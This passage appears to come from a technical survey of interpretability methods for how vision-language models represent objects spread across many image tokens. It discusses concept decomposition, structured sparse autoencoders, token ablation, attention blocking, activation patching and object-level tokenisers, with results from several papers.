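For "dog", they selected 3,693 COCO images where both the model's caption and a human caption contained the word. From each image they took one vector, at layer 31 of 32, from the first position where the model predicted "dog". They stacked these vectors as the columns of a matrix Z and decomposed it into 20 concepts:

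minimise ‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁, with V ≥ 0

Each column of U is a concept, and V holds each concept's strength in each image. The method is called semi-NMF because only V has to be non-negative. The penalty has the same form as in an ordinary SAE, but each vector represents the model's use of a word for a whole image.

Parekh and colleagues describe each concept with the five images where it is strongest and a list of words, which they get by applying the logit lens to its vector. The concepts for "dog" included black fur, brown fur, long hair, puppies, running or playing, dogs with cats, and hot dogs.

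To evaluate the concepts, they found the strongest concept in each test image and used CLIP to measure how well that concept's words fitted the image. They also measured the average share of words shared by two concepts in the same dictionary. The table shows results for DePALM, a captioning model that combines a CLIP encoder with a frozen language model.

| Method | Fit, "dog" | Shared words, "dog" | Fit, "bus" | Shared words, "bus" |
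|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | – | 0.507 | – |
| Longest vectors in Z | 0.546 | 37.1% | 0.667 | 62.2% |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.4% | 0.509 | 0.2% |
| k-means | 0.599 | 50.1% | 0.645 | 48.7% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 8.6% | 0.634 | 17.7% |
| Human captions | 0.783 | – | 0.736 | – |

Semi-NMF's main advantage is that its concepts were more varied, sharing far fewer words than those from k-means. It fitted the images about as well as k-means, with no statistically significant difference for either word. For "dog", Semi-NMF closed about a third of the gap between random words and human captions. The fit for "dog" was still 0.602 with an MAE encoder, so the high scores don't come only from using CLIP for both the encoder and the evaluation.

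A smaller check compared four of the "dog" concepts with hand-labelled test images. All the images where the hot dog concept was strong showed hot dogs. The matching share was 93.3% for the black dog concept and 76% for the brown or orange dog concept. It was only 50% for the bulldog concept, which was also strong for toy dogs. None of these tests shows whether the model uses the concepts to write its captions, a question Parekh and colleagues leave to other methods.

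The main drawback of this approach is that it loses information about location. Each image contributes one vector, which doesn't record which patches it drew on. DePALM makes that information harder to recover because it compresses the image into 10 visual tokens before the language model receives it.

LLaVA keeps one visual token per patch, so Parekh and colleagues could map each concept onto the image by taking the dot product of its vector with every visual token at the same layer. They show a few maps but don't measure their accuracy. The maps are also valid only if a direction learned where the model predicts a word has the same meaning in a visual token. There is some evidence that it does. When Parekh and colleagues decomposed visual tokens that decoded to "dog", at least six of the 20 concepts resembled ones from the text side. Those visual tokens come before the caption and can't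 use information from it, so the similarity can't have come from its words.

Even an accurate map wouldn't separate two objects with the same name. If a photograph shows a black dog and a brown dog, the method takes a single vector from the first place where the model predicts "dog", and that vector may contain information about both colours. An object that the caption leaves out has no vector.

### A penalty on groups of tokens

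SAEs can keep one set of features per token and still take groups into account. An ordinary L1 penalty adds up every feature's strength on every token. A group penalty first combines each feature's strengths over a group g and then adds up the results:

Σⱼ √(Σ_{i in g} zᵢⱼ²)

where zᵢⱼ is the strength of feature j on token i. The table compares the two penalties on a group of four tokens.

| Active features | L1 penalty | Group penalty |
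|---|---|---|
| one feature with strength 1 on all four tokens | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 |
| four features, each with strength 1 on a different token | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

The L1 penalty is the same whether or not the tokens share a feature, but the group penalty is lower when they do. This reduction grows with the size of the group. When one feature covers a 150-token object, the L1 penalty is 150 and the group penalty is about 12.

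The group penalty can reverse L1's preference for combined features such as "dog's ear". Suppose a dog covers six tokens, each showing a different part, and each token is the sum of a "dog" direction and a part direction, which are orthogonal and have length 1. Under L1, the total penalty is 12 with separate features for "dog" and the six parts, but 6 × √2 ≈ 8.49 with six combined features. Under the group penalty, the total is √6 + 6 ≈ 8.45 with separate features and still 8.49 with combined ones. With five parts or fewer, the combined features would still have the lower penalty.

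The penalty also favors a shared feature when the group wrongly includes more than one object. If two of the four tokens lie on a dog and two on a sofa, the penalty is 2.83 for separate "dog" and "sofa" features but 2 for one feature that covers both. Reconstruction error discourages this merging, because a single direction can't reproduce two very different tokens. But it may not prevent merging if attention has already made the dog and sofa tokens similar.

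### Group penalties on image patches

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* applies a group penalty to the image tokens inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. To form the groups, the researchers average the attention between patches over all layers and convert it to a distance. They multiply this distance by a power of the patches' distance in the grid, because attention alone grouped some unrelated patches that were far apart. A clustering algorithm then merges patches step by step into regions.

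They add a second penalty, called exclusive sparsity, to discourage a feature from appearing in several regions. For each feature it is

(Σ_g s_g)²

where s_g is the square root of the number of tokens in region g on which the feature is active. The researchers count only whether a feature is active, so its strength doesn't affect either penalty. A feature that is active on four tokens in one region costs 2² = 4. If the four tokens lie in four different regions, it costs 4² = 16.

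This penalty could cause problems in scenes with repeated objects. If two cats each cover four tokens, one "cat" feature has a penalty of (2 + 2)² = 16, while a separate feature for each cat gives a total penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. The penalty therefore favours splitting the category, although both cats are equally good examples of it.

At layer 15, the average best overlap between a feature's active patches and a region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. But the regions in this test came from the same clustering procedure as those in training. The result therefore shows that the penalties worked as designed, but not whether the features match objects that people would outline.

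*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to correct for region size. It replaces the sum inside the square root with an average, so the penalty for one feature that covers a whole region is 1 whether the region has four tokens or a hundred. With the sum, the penalty would be 2 for four tokens and 10 for a hundred.

They also encourage phrases and image regions to share features during training. For each phrase, they find the region that its tokens attend to most in the frozen model. They then make the phrase's features more similar to that region's features than to those of other regions in the image.

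One score in an ablation on photographs taken by blind people is each feature's footprint, the share of image patches where the feature is active. The other two scores assess whether a feature has a consistent meaning and whether it matches the text.

| Training | Footprint | Consistency (MS Lift) | Match with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary SAE | 0.312 | 0.0139 | 0.048 |
| with region penalties | 0.120 | 0.0049 | 0.012 |
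| with phrase alignment | 0.359 | 0.0191 | 0.039 |
| full method | 0.083 | 0.0214 | 0.084 |

Region penalties alone made features more compact but less meaningful on both scores, so a compact map doesn't show that a feature is meaningful. It also doesn't show that the feature covers a whole object, since a feature for part of a dog's head would be compact too. Combining the penalties with phrase alignment did best on all three measures, although the alignment relies on attention to find the right region, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge may be noisy.

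### Longer units in text

Research on text has tried two further ways of linking tokens. One is the temporal SAE, from Bhalla and colleagues, which still encodes every token separately but reserves part of the dictionary for features that change slowly. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as adding a loss that encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features in that part. Features in the rest of the dictionary can vary freely from token to token.

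Chunk-level SAEs, which Wang and colleagues introduce, average the tokens before encoding them. A chunk is a run of 32 to 512 tokens, and its vector is

μ = (1/L) Σ hₜ

where L is the number of tokens and hₜ is the vector of token t. A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average. A Cross-Chunk SAE uses it to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk in the same document, which rewards features for content that both passages share. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so attention can't pass information between them. A Joint-Chunk SAE does both tasks, with part of its dictionary reserved for features that serve both.

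Wang and colleagues trained all the SAEs on the same billion tokens from one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. In a random sample of 1,000 dictionary entries, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features represented a stable concept that no simple surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% for a token-level BatchTopK SAE. When they rewrote passages about backtracking to remove words such as "wait", a Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the passages, while features from the two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. However, the temporal SAE did best at detecting reasoning in the original passages.

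Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. The correct passage was among its top five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. Its advantage may be smaller on other tasks, because this test closely resembles its training, which involved predicting one passage from another in the same document.

Neither approach transfers directly to images. A temporal loss would link neighbouring patches, including pairs that cross an object's border. An object of 10 × 15 patches has 275 adjacent pairs inside it and 50 that cross its border. An object of 2 × 3 patches has 7 pairs inside it and 10 that cross its border, so the loss would link its patches to the background more often than to each other.

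Averaging an object's tokens would avoid this if the outline were correct, but it would weaken any direction found on only some of those tokens. For example, the mug's handle takes up 15 of its 120 tokens, so a direction found only on the handle would have one eighth of its strength in the average. An SAE with a limited number of active features could easily leave it out. The two image SAEs described above avoid this weakening because they encode every patch separately and use regions only in the training loss.

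### What each grouping preserves

The table compares the methods by how they form groups and what they keep.

| Method | Who or what chooses the group | Overlapping objects and parts | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE and CRAFT | a superpixel algorithm or random crops | crops can overlap but may mix several objects | kept for each segment or crop |
| Named masks (Elisha and colleagues) | a list of attributes and a segmentation model | a part and the whole can have separate masks | maps only for convolutional networks |
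| VTCD | clustering of each head's keys | different heads can group tokens differently | kept for each token, through time |
| Word position (Parekh and colleagues) | the researcher's choice of word and the model's attention | objects with the same name can mix | lost, with approximate maps in some models |
| Group penalties | clustering by attention and distance | one region per patch, but several features per region | kept for each patch |
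| Chunk-level SAEs (text) | the researcher's choice of length | everything in a chunk enters one average | kept only for the chunk |

VTCD and the group penalties are better suited to studying what a model itself represents, because their groups come from the model's own activations. The groups may still not be objects, since attention and keys can also link patches because they are close together or have the same class. A group penalty would then train the features to reflect those links.

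Methods that put each patch in only one region have trouble capturing both an object and its parts. For example, if a whole mug is one region, nothing encourages a feature to cover exactly the handle, but making the handle its own region removes the incentive for a "mug" feature shared by all the parts. Clustering that merges patches step by step produces regions at both levels, so a group penalty could include nested regions. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* and Yao and colleagues both use a single division of each image.

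The word position is convenient for studying a category, such as what a model distinguishes among dogs, because it needs no masks and often gives concepts that a person can name. Studying one particular dog requires a method that keeps image positions. If an image contains two dogs, a strong "black" concept at the word position shows that the model represents a black dog somewhere in the image, but not which dog is black.

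## Intervening on all the tokens of an object

A feature can be active on every token of a dog and still have no effect on the model's answer. Ablation can show whether the model uses the dog's tokens. Shuffling the binding signal or switching off one SAE feature leaves the rest of each token unchanged. Testing the object itself requires changing all its tokens together, because changing them one at a time can give misleading results.

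### Why removing one token at a time fails

Suppose a dog covers four tokens and a VLM correctly answers "dog" to a question about the picture. Any one of the four tokens might be enough for the model to answer correctly, or it might need all four.

| Tokens removed | Any one token is enough | All four are needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | "dog" | "dog" |
| one | "dog" | wrong |
| two or three | "dog" | wrong |
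| all four | wrong | wrong |

If any one of the dog's four tokens is enough for the model to answer correctly, removing each token alone changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the dog's tokens. If the model needs all four, removing any one of them ruins the answer. Each token then appears to account for the whole effect, so the four effects add up to 400%.

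Removing different numbers of tokens distinguishes these cases. A quick version is to remove three of the object's four tokens. The model can still answer correctly if one token is enough, but not if it needs all four.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the tokens. Imagine removing the four tokens one after another, in every possible order. A token's Shapley value is the average change at the moment of its removal:

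φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(S) − f(S and i)]

Here S is the set of tokens already removed, and f(S) is the model's score without them, which in this example is 1 for "dog" and 0 for a wrong answer. If one token is enough for the model to answer "dog", the answer changes only when the last token is removed. If all four are necessary, it changes as soon as the first is removed. Each token comes first in 6 of the 24 orders and last in another 6, so its value is one quarter in both cases, and the four values add up to the full effect.

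The values are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the tokens can replace one another. Determining that requires results for sets of different sizes.

Four tokens form 16 sets, but 12 tokens form 4,096 and 150 tokens form about 10⁴⁵. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, or calculate them for a few large groups, such as a dog's head, body and tail. In experiments on VLMs, they usually remove the whole object at once and compare the result with removing a few smaller or larger sets.

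### Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

The experiment starts with a mask of the object and a rule for converting the mask into a set of tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) includes every token that overlaps the mask by at least one pixel. Under this rule, the misaligned object of 140 by 210 pixels has 176 tokens, 50 of which also contain background. The test is worth repeating with a margin of one or two tokens around the object, since attention in the image encoder may have copied information about the object into neighbouring tokens.

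The effect also depends on where in the model the tokens are removed. Schaumlöffel and colleagues remove them as they enter the language model, as do Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. The encoder has already run by then, so any information it copied from the object into background tokens remains. Painting over the object's pixels would remove that information too, so comparing the effects of the two methods gives a rough idea of how much of the object's information lies outside its mask.

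The removed tokens have to be replaced with something. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the language model received in training, so it could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the object. Both groups instead use an average image token, computed from ImageNet photographs. Neo and colleagues chose it partly to keep the vector's length normal, because image tokens are typically much longer vectors than text tokens. But the average of many vectors can't be longer than their average length, and it is usually shorter. A block of identical tokens is also unusual. The average token reduces the disruption but doesn't rule it out.

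Controls show whether the damage comes from removing this object's tokens or from removing tokens in general. The simplest control removes the same number of random tokens. Removing the same number of high-norm tokens tests whether the model gets its information about the object from a summary of the whole image. Both research groups also remove the tokens that score highest on integrated gradients, an attribution method that estimates how much each input contributes to the output.

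One weakness of random tokens as a control is that they are scattered, so each removed token leaves neighbours that may hold similar information, while removing an object takes out a whole region. Removing a block of the same shape elsewhere in the image would be a fairer comparison, but neither paper reports one.

Finally, the score has to account for models guessing from context. Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased objects from photographs and filled the gaps with plausible background. According to the supplement to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, the models still answered yes to "Is there a … in the image?" in 56% to 70% of these cases. Asking for a list of objects instead lowered the rate to between 27% and 45%. To control for guessing, Neo and colleagues kept only the 4,318 images in which the model identified the object normally but failed once noise covered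 it.

### Removing small objects from LLaVA

Neo and colleagues used COCO photographs with one small object of the relevant kind and fewer than four annotated objects. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image, to say whether the object was present, or to answer a specific question such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong. The token counts are for the first two tests.

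| Tokens removed | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| object and one-token margin | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| object and two-token margin | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| highest gradients | 10 | 20.5% | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| highest gradients | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
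| high-norm | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

Removing the object's tokens and a one-token margin around them did more damage than removing 40 high-gradient tokens, even though those were chosen for their influence on the answer. Removing 40 random tokens had almost no effect. Neo and colleagues conclude that information about an object is concentrated around its location in the image.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. In the description and yes-or-no tests, every figure for object and high-gradient tokens is a multiple of 1/39, so they probably come from about 39 images. If so, the object tokens' lead over 40 high-gradient tokens in the description test is nine images. The results for a related model, LLaVA-Phi, appear to come from a much larger sample and support the same conclusion. Removing the object's tokens and a one-token margin around them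 changed 86.5% of LLaVA-Phi's yes-or-no answers, compared with 26.6% for removing 40 high-gradient tokens and none for removing 40 random ones.

The effect of the margin is surprisingly large. Because of the noise filter, covering an object's pixels should make the model miss nearly all these objects, but removing the objects' own tokens made it omit only a third of the objects from its descriptions. Much of the information must therefore lie outside the mask, and a good part of it seems to be in the margin. Some of the neighbouring tokens may contain a small part of the object, while others may have received information through attention. Removing the margin alone would show whether it can replace the object's own tokens, but Neo and colleagues don't report that test.

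We can conclude little from the high-norm control, because removing three tokens rarely matters. Schaumlöffel and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. When they removed the high-norm tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 1% of the total, the share of objects it named correctly rose from 58.1% to 59.5%. Removing the 1% of tokens with the highest gradients lowered it to 52.7%. The first result is consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that LLaVA does just as well without its high-norm tokens.

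Ablation can also test whether a model uses the information a lens shows. In a picture of several apples, Neo and colleagues found background tokens that decoded to numbers, possibly the number of apples. Removing those tokens didn't change the model's description, so the description may not have depended on those numbers.

### Interiors, borders and duplicate views

Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran a larger test with objects of many sizes. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 to name the objects in an image and to give a bounding box for one of them. A box's score is the average success rate at overlap levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with the correct box.

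| Tokens removed | LLaVA-7B, naming | LLaVA-7B, box | InternVL, naming | InternVL, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58.1% | 35.3% | 83.3% | 72.6% |
| interior of the object | 55.3% | 31.7% | 81.9% | 72.4% |
| whole object | 19.4% | 5.9% | 33.2% | 11.3% |
| object and one-token margin | 11.3% | 0.7% | 23.7% | 3.8% |
| highest gradients, similar number | 44.0% | 15.8% | 71.0% | 16.2% |
| random, similar number | 56.6% | 35.1% | 83.0% | 70.5% |

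With all of an object's tokens removed, the models still named it in about 20% to 30% of cases. This was no more often than they listed objects that had been erased from the photograph, so these answers may be guesses from context.

Removing the object's interior tokens (all but the outermost layer) had little effect. The remaining border was usually enough for both tasks, much as one token was enough in the four-token example. The averages somewhat understate the effect of removal, because small objects have no interior tokens to remove.

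The redundancy is clearer in InternVL, which processes a small version of the whole image along with up to six detailed crops, so the language model receives most objects twice. Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed the object from one view at a time and then from both.

| Object removed from | Drop in naming | Drop in box score |
|---|---|---|
| crops only | 6.6 points | 9.7 points |
| whole-image view only | 9.5 points | 36.4 points |
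| both | 50.1 points | 61.4 points |

With only two groups, the Shapley values are easy to calculate. For naming, removing the object from the crops lowers the score by 6.6 points if done first and by 50.1 − 9.5 = 40.6 points if done after removing it from the whole-image view. The average, 23.6 points, is the Shapley value for the crops. The same calculation gives 26.5 points for the whole-image view. The two views are therefore about equally important for naming, even though removing the object from only one of them has little effect. For the box, the values are about 17 points for the crops and 44 for the whole-image view.

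Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this synergy rather than redundancy, because each view can make up for moderate damage to the other but the model fails without both. Redundancy seems to describe naming better, because one view was usually enough. But removing small objects from either view cut the box score by more than half, so the model seemed to need both views for them.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues next tested whether the arrangement of an object's tokens matters. When they shuffled the tokens inside the mask, LLaVA-7B's box score stayed at 35.3%. When they copied random tokens from the object into a ring around it, the predicted box grew to match. They call this containerization, meaning that the model treats the object's tokens as a container whose extent sets the box, regardless of the tokens' order.

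This describes LLaVA well but not InternVL. Shuffling the object's tokens lowered InternVL's box score from 72.6% to 37.7%. One possible reason is that InternVL's boxes were more accurate to begin with, and a precise box may depend on details that LLaVA never used.

Even shuffling every token in the image hardly changed how well the models named objects. Categories such as "dog" therefore don't seem to be multi-token concepts at this point in the network, because the model can recognise them without information about how the tokens are arranged. An object's extent is a multi-token concept, however, because a single token can't show where the object begins and ends.

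### How the information reaches the answer

Blocking attention to an object's tokens is a gentler test than removing them, because it leaves the tokens intact and stops only some of their information from reaching other tokens. Neo and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt, where LLaVA predicts its answer, from attending to the object's tokens and a one-token margin around them. Blocking this attention in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance on the specific questions to 82% of its normal level, a larger drop than for any other group of layers. Blocking it in every layer reduced performance only to 67%.

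The model could therefore still answer most questions when the last token had no direct access to the object. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) help explain this in *What's in the Image?*. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 COCO images and blocked the words of its description from attending to the image, while the words of the request, "describe the image", still could. A language model then compared the objects in the new description with those in the original, using an F1 score that penalises both missing and invented objects. The average score was 0.4. Even with little or no blocking, it reached only about 0.8 because the comparison was imprecise.

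The request doesn't describe the picture, so its tokens must have picked up information about the image during processing. That information was mostly about the main objects. For a picture of a cat in a bathroom sink, the model still mentioned the cat and the sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste.

When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the request tokens from attending to the image, the score fell to 0, although the description could still draw on the image directly. The model often output an apology saying it couldn't see an image. This shows that the request tokens need to attend to the image for the model to describe it, but not that all the visual information passes through them. The model may need this attention only to detect that there is an image.

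Details seem to pass more directly from the image to the description. Letting the description attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40 brought the score back to between 0.75 and 0.81. In layers 30 to 40, attention from the words for an object peaked on that object or within one token of it in 72.8% of cases.

Blocking only the last token's attention to an object can underestimate how much the model uses that object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues avoided this by stopping every token after the image from attending to the object. This did the most damage in the early and middle layers of LLaVA and in the middle to late layers of InternVL.

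They then looked for the attention heads responsible, using 50 photographs and copies with the object erased. They ran the model on both versions and copied the output of one head, at the prompt tokens, from the original run into the run without the object. The mediation fraction measures how far this closes the gap between the two:

MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source)

P is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, which is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. "Source" is the original image and "base" is the copy without the object. If the perplexity is 5 without the object, 1 with it and 4 after patching, the head has a mediation fraction of 0.25.

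Only a few heads had high values, mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. The heads for naming objects were largely different from those for drawing boxes, but switching off the naming heads also made the boxes much worse. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the model identifies an object before it works out its extent.

Testing heads one at a time has the same weakness as testing tokens one at a time. If two heads can restore the answer only together, each gets a value near zero, so more heads may be involved than it appears. Some heads had negative values, meaning their output from the original image made the correct answer less likely in the edited one. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) applied the same method to questions about spatial relations and also found negative values, which it attributes to conflicts between the copied activations and the rest of the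 run.

### Why an object is harder to swap than a word

Removing an object shows that a model depends on it, but swapping it for another can show what information the model gets from it. Swapping is often simple in text. "The cat slept" and "The dog slept" differ in one word, and if each word is a single token, a researcher can patch the activations at that position.

Suppose a researcher wants to replace an object that covers 10 by 15 patches with a mug that covers 10 by 12 patches in another photograph. The mug has 120 tokens for 150 positions, so the other 30 must be filled with background. If the mug was on the left of its photograph and the object is on the right, the mug's tokens may still carry information about their old position. The two outlines also cut through different patches, and the tokens along the mug's border contain information about the table in its original photograph.

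Matched image pairs avoid these problems by differing in only one object or property. The tokens then correspond one to one, and any change in the output comes from that difference. Erasing an object from a photograph and filling the gap produces such a pair, provided the edit leaves no traces. Many researchers generate their own images instead, because that gives them full control over size and position.

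Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, went furthest in making images resemble text. Their images contained simple coloured shapes, each fitting inside a single 32-pixel patch or exactly four smaller ones. They trained vision transformers to judge whether two shapes matched in both form and colour.

To test how CLIP represents shape and colour, they searched for the part of a token's vector that encodes each property. They then copied only one of these parts from another image. In the early layers, this could turn a "different" pair into a "same" pair without affecting the other property. Because the search selects whatever part makes the swap succeed, it might find one that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, they gave both shapes an artificial colour. The model classified them as the same when this colour was a sum of real colour vectors,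 but not when it was a random vector.

Attention patterns suggested that the model processed each shape first and compared the two afterwards. Up to about layer 6 of 12, each shape's tokens attended mostly to other tokens in the same shape, and attention to the other shape peaked around the end of this stage. In later layers, the shapes' tokens attended almost entirely to the background, so Lepori and colleagues suspect that the comparison moved into background tokens that act like registers. If so, an object's mask may locate its information well in early layers but poorly in later ones. Some models, including one trained from scratch, lacked the clear two-stage pattern.

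### Swapping objects that appear in several crops

Many recent VLMs divide an image into overlapping views, so a swap has to replace the object in every view. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) did this with LLaVA-OneVision-7B in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*. Their images showed two 3D shapes, such as a green sphere and a red cube, and the text stated that the green object contained item P and the red object contained item I. To answer "What does the sphere contain?", the model had to link the sphere to the words "green object".

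Each shape took up 5 × 5 tokens in each of two crops. The swap worked best with a three-token margin around the shape, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 tokens per crop, or 242 in total. Only 50 of these contained the object, so the result doesn't show that the object's own tokens would have been enough.

Saravanan and colleagues replaced the green sphere's tokens with those of a yellow cone from another image and asked the model what the cone contained. The model favoured item P, which belonged to the sphere. They argue that each object's tokens contain a binding vector that also appears in the words for that object and its item. The vector depends on which of the two objects the tokens represent, not on its shape or colour.

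For a more direct test, they averaged the difference between the same object's tokens in the two positions. They added this difference to one object's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% for one object and 5% for the other, which means the model had swapped the items. Applying the matching edit to the items as well restored accuracy to at least 95%, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

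Those controls make it hard to explain the swap as general damage. It is less clear what the vector represents, because the two objects always appeared in the same two places. Changing the tokens' positions in the language model's sequence made no difference, but the image encoder had already processed them at their original locations. The "binding vector" may therefore encode where the object was in the picture.

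### Position codes and the background

Assouel and colleagues found position codes of this kind, called spatial indices, in VLMs. To trace these codes through the network, they used images such as an orange triangle beside a purple one, with a prompt that mentioned the orange triangle and left the model to name the other object. A matched image swapped the two triangles. They copied the output of individual heads between the two runs and found three steps in Qwen2-VL. Heads in layers 12 to 16 find the position of the object in the prompt, heads in layers 18 and 19 select the position of the remaining object, and later heads use that position to retrieve its colour and shape.

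They also tested whether this position code is present in all the patches of an object. For a question about the colour of one shape, they edited the keys of every patch on both objects:

new keys of object 0 = K₀ + α(d₁ − d₀)

new keys of object 1 = K₁ + α(d₀ − d₁)

Here K₀ and K₁ are the original keys, d₀ and d₁ are the average keys at the two positions, and α is the strength of the edit, set to 2. The edit swaps the position codes and leaves each object's colour in place. If later heads look up the colour by position, the model should give the other object's colour. It usually did in all six models tested this way.

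In realistic computer-generated scenes with two animals, editing the position codes in the heads changed the answer as predicted more than 79% of the time in all seven models. However, Assouel and colleagues tried many edit strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination, so the rate for settings chosen in advance could be lower.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* that intervening on an object's own tokens may not be enough to change a model's answer. They used images of three coloured squares in a row and asked, for example, which colour was to the left of the green square. They exchanged the tokens of the left and right squares with those from a matched image, which kept the colours in place and changed only the information about order. Qwen2-VL-7B's answer didn't reliably change. When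 they also exchanged the tokens of the background strips above and below the squares, the answer switched to the colour of the square on the other side.

Each strip was four tokens wide in a 12 × 12 grid. If the strips ran the full height of the image, exchanging two of them replaced 96 of the 144 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the squares alone weren't enough, but it doesn't show how much of the background the model needed.

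Cui and colleagues then removed the order information from both the squares and the background before the tokens entered the language model. The model still answered better than chance, and exchanging only the squares' tokens in its middle layers now switched the answer. The language model seems to build its own representation of order in the objects' tokens when the encoder's is missing. In the normal images, the order information in the background probably hid this second representation, just as one remaining token hides the effect of removing the others.

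This may also explain why Assouel and colleagues succeeded by editing only the objects. They doubled the strength of the position code, which could be enough to override conflicting information in the background, while Cui and colleagues copied tokens at their normal strength. The two experiments also used different questions, one about the colour of a named shape and the other about spatial order. Repeating Assouel and colleagues' edit with α = 1, on images where the background still encodes the original order, would show how much of the difference comes from the strength of the edit.

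## Making tokens that follow objects

All these interventions require a researcher to decide which patches stand for the object. Researchers can instead change the model so that each token covers one object, or one part of it. Several groups have built tokenisers that do this, mostly to improve accuracy or save computation. These tokenisers make an object easier to find among the tokens, but they also fix in advance what counts as an object.

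### From a region to a vector

A transformer's tokens must all have the same length, while regions of an image differ in size and outline. The 2025 version of *Subobject-level Image Tokenization* has a simple solution. Chen and colleagues first assign every pixel to one region. A frozen encoder such as DINOv2 processes the whole image, and they stretch its grid of features to match the segmentation. Each region i then gets two vectors:

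cᵢ = average of the features over the region's pixels

pᵢ = [mᵢ, bᵢ]

The average cᵢ loses the region's shape and position, so pᵢ supplies them. The first part of pᵢ, mᵢ, is the region's outline within its bounding box, shrunk to a small fixed grid. The second part, bᵢ, is four numbers that describe the box as fractions of the image. A small network combines cᵢ and pᵢ into the final token, which has the same length whatever the region's size.

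An earlier version of the system fed up to 1,024 pixels from each region to a 327-million-parameter autoencoder, which compressed them to 768 numbers. In the later version, plain averaging worked well as long as each region was reasonably uniform in meaning.

### One token per object

ObjecTok, which Wang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, trains a single token to hold an object's content, outline and position. The segmentation model ODISE proposes the objects, each with a mask and a confidence score. Alpha-CLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, turns each object into a set of tokens. A learned query vector then attends to these tokens and condenses them into one.

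The training loss has three parts:

L = L_sem + L_rec + L_pred

The first part pulls the token toward Alpha-CLIP's summary of the object, taken at random from either the image or the object's name. In the second, a decoder sees only some of the mask's patches and predicts the rest using the token. In the third, the decoder predicts the object's bounding box. A token that encoded only the object's name, such as "mug", would give poor predictions in the last two parts.

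Wang and colleagues then froze this encoder and added its tokens to a VLM built like LLaVA-1.5. A small network turns each object's confidence score into a vector and adds it to the object's token, so that the language model can learn to rely less on low-confidence masks. The VLM also keeps the ordinary patch tokens, so for a picture with ten objects, the language model receives 576 patch tokens and ten object tokens.

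They tested the result on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in a picture. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common, or (in the "adversarial" set) because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

| Questions | LLaVA-1.5, accuracy | ObjecTok, accuracy | LLaVA-1.5, F1 | ObjecTok, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 88.00% | 90.55% | 87.14% | 90.84% |
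| popular | 87.43% | 88.60% | 86.24% | 88.48% |
| adversarial | 85.50% | 85.57% | 84.46% | 85.60% |

The adversarial results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that object tokens reduce hallucination, meaning reports of objects that aren't there. Half of those questions concern objects that are present, so one can calculate the rates of missed objects and false reports from accuracy and F1. ObjecTok missed about 14% of the present objects, compared with 21% for LLaVA-1.5, but it wrongly answered "yes" for about 15% of the absent ones, compared with 8%. The popular questions show the same pattern, so the model seems to have become better at detecting objects but somewhat more likely to report absent ones.

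A second benchmark, MME, scores each task from 0 to 200, and random answers would get about 75. Wang and colleagues used it to test what each component adds.

| Version | Existence | Count | Position | Colour | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full ObjecTok | 195.00 | 178.33 | 140.00 | 170.00 | 137.86 |
| no outline or box training | 170.00 | 165.00 | 113.33 | 151.67 | 110.71 |
| no confidence scores | 145.00 | 156.67 | 140.00 | 136.67 | 107.86 |
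| no patch tokens | 110.00 | 108.33 | 93.33 | 88.33 | 93.57 |

Without patch tokens, every score is closer to chance than to the full model's score. Colour scores drop the most, and Wang and colleagues think the patch tokens carry most of the colour information. The object tokens therefore supplement the patch tokens but can't yet replace them.

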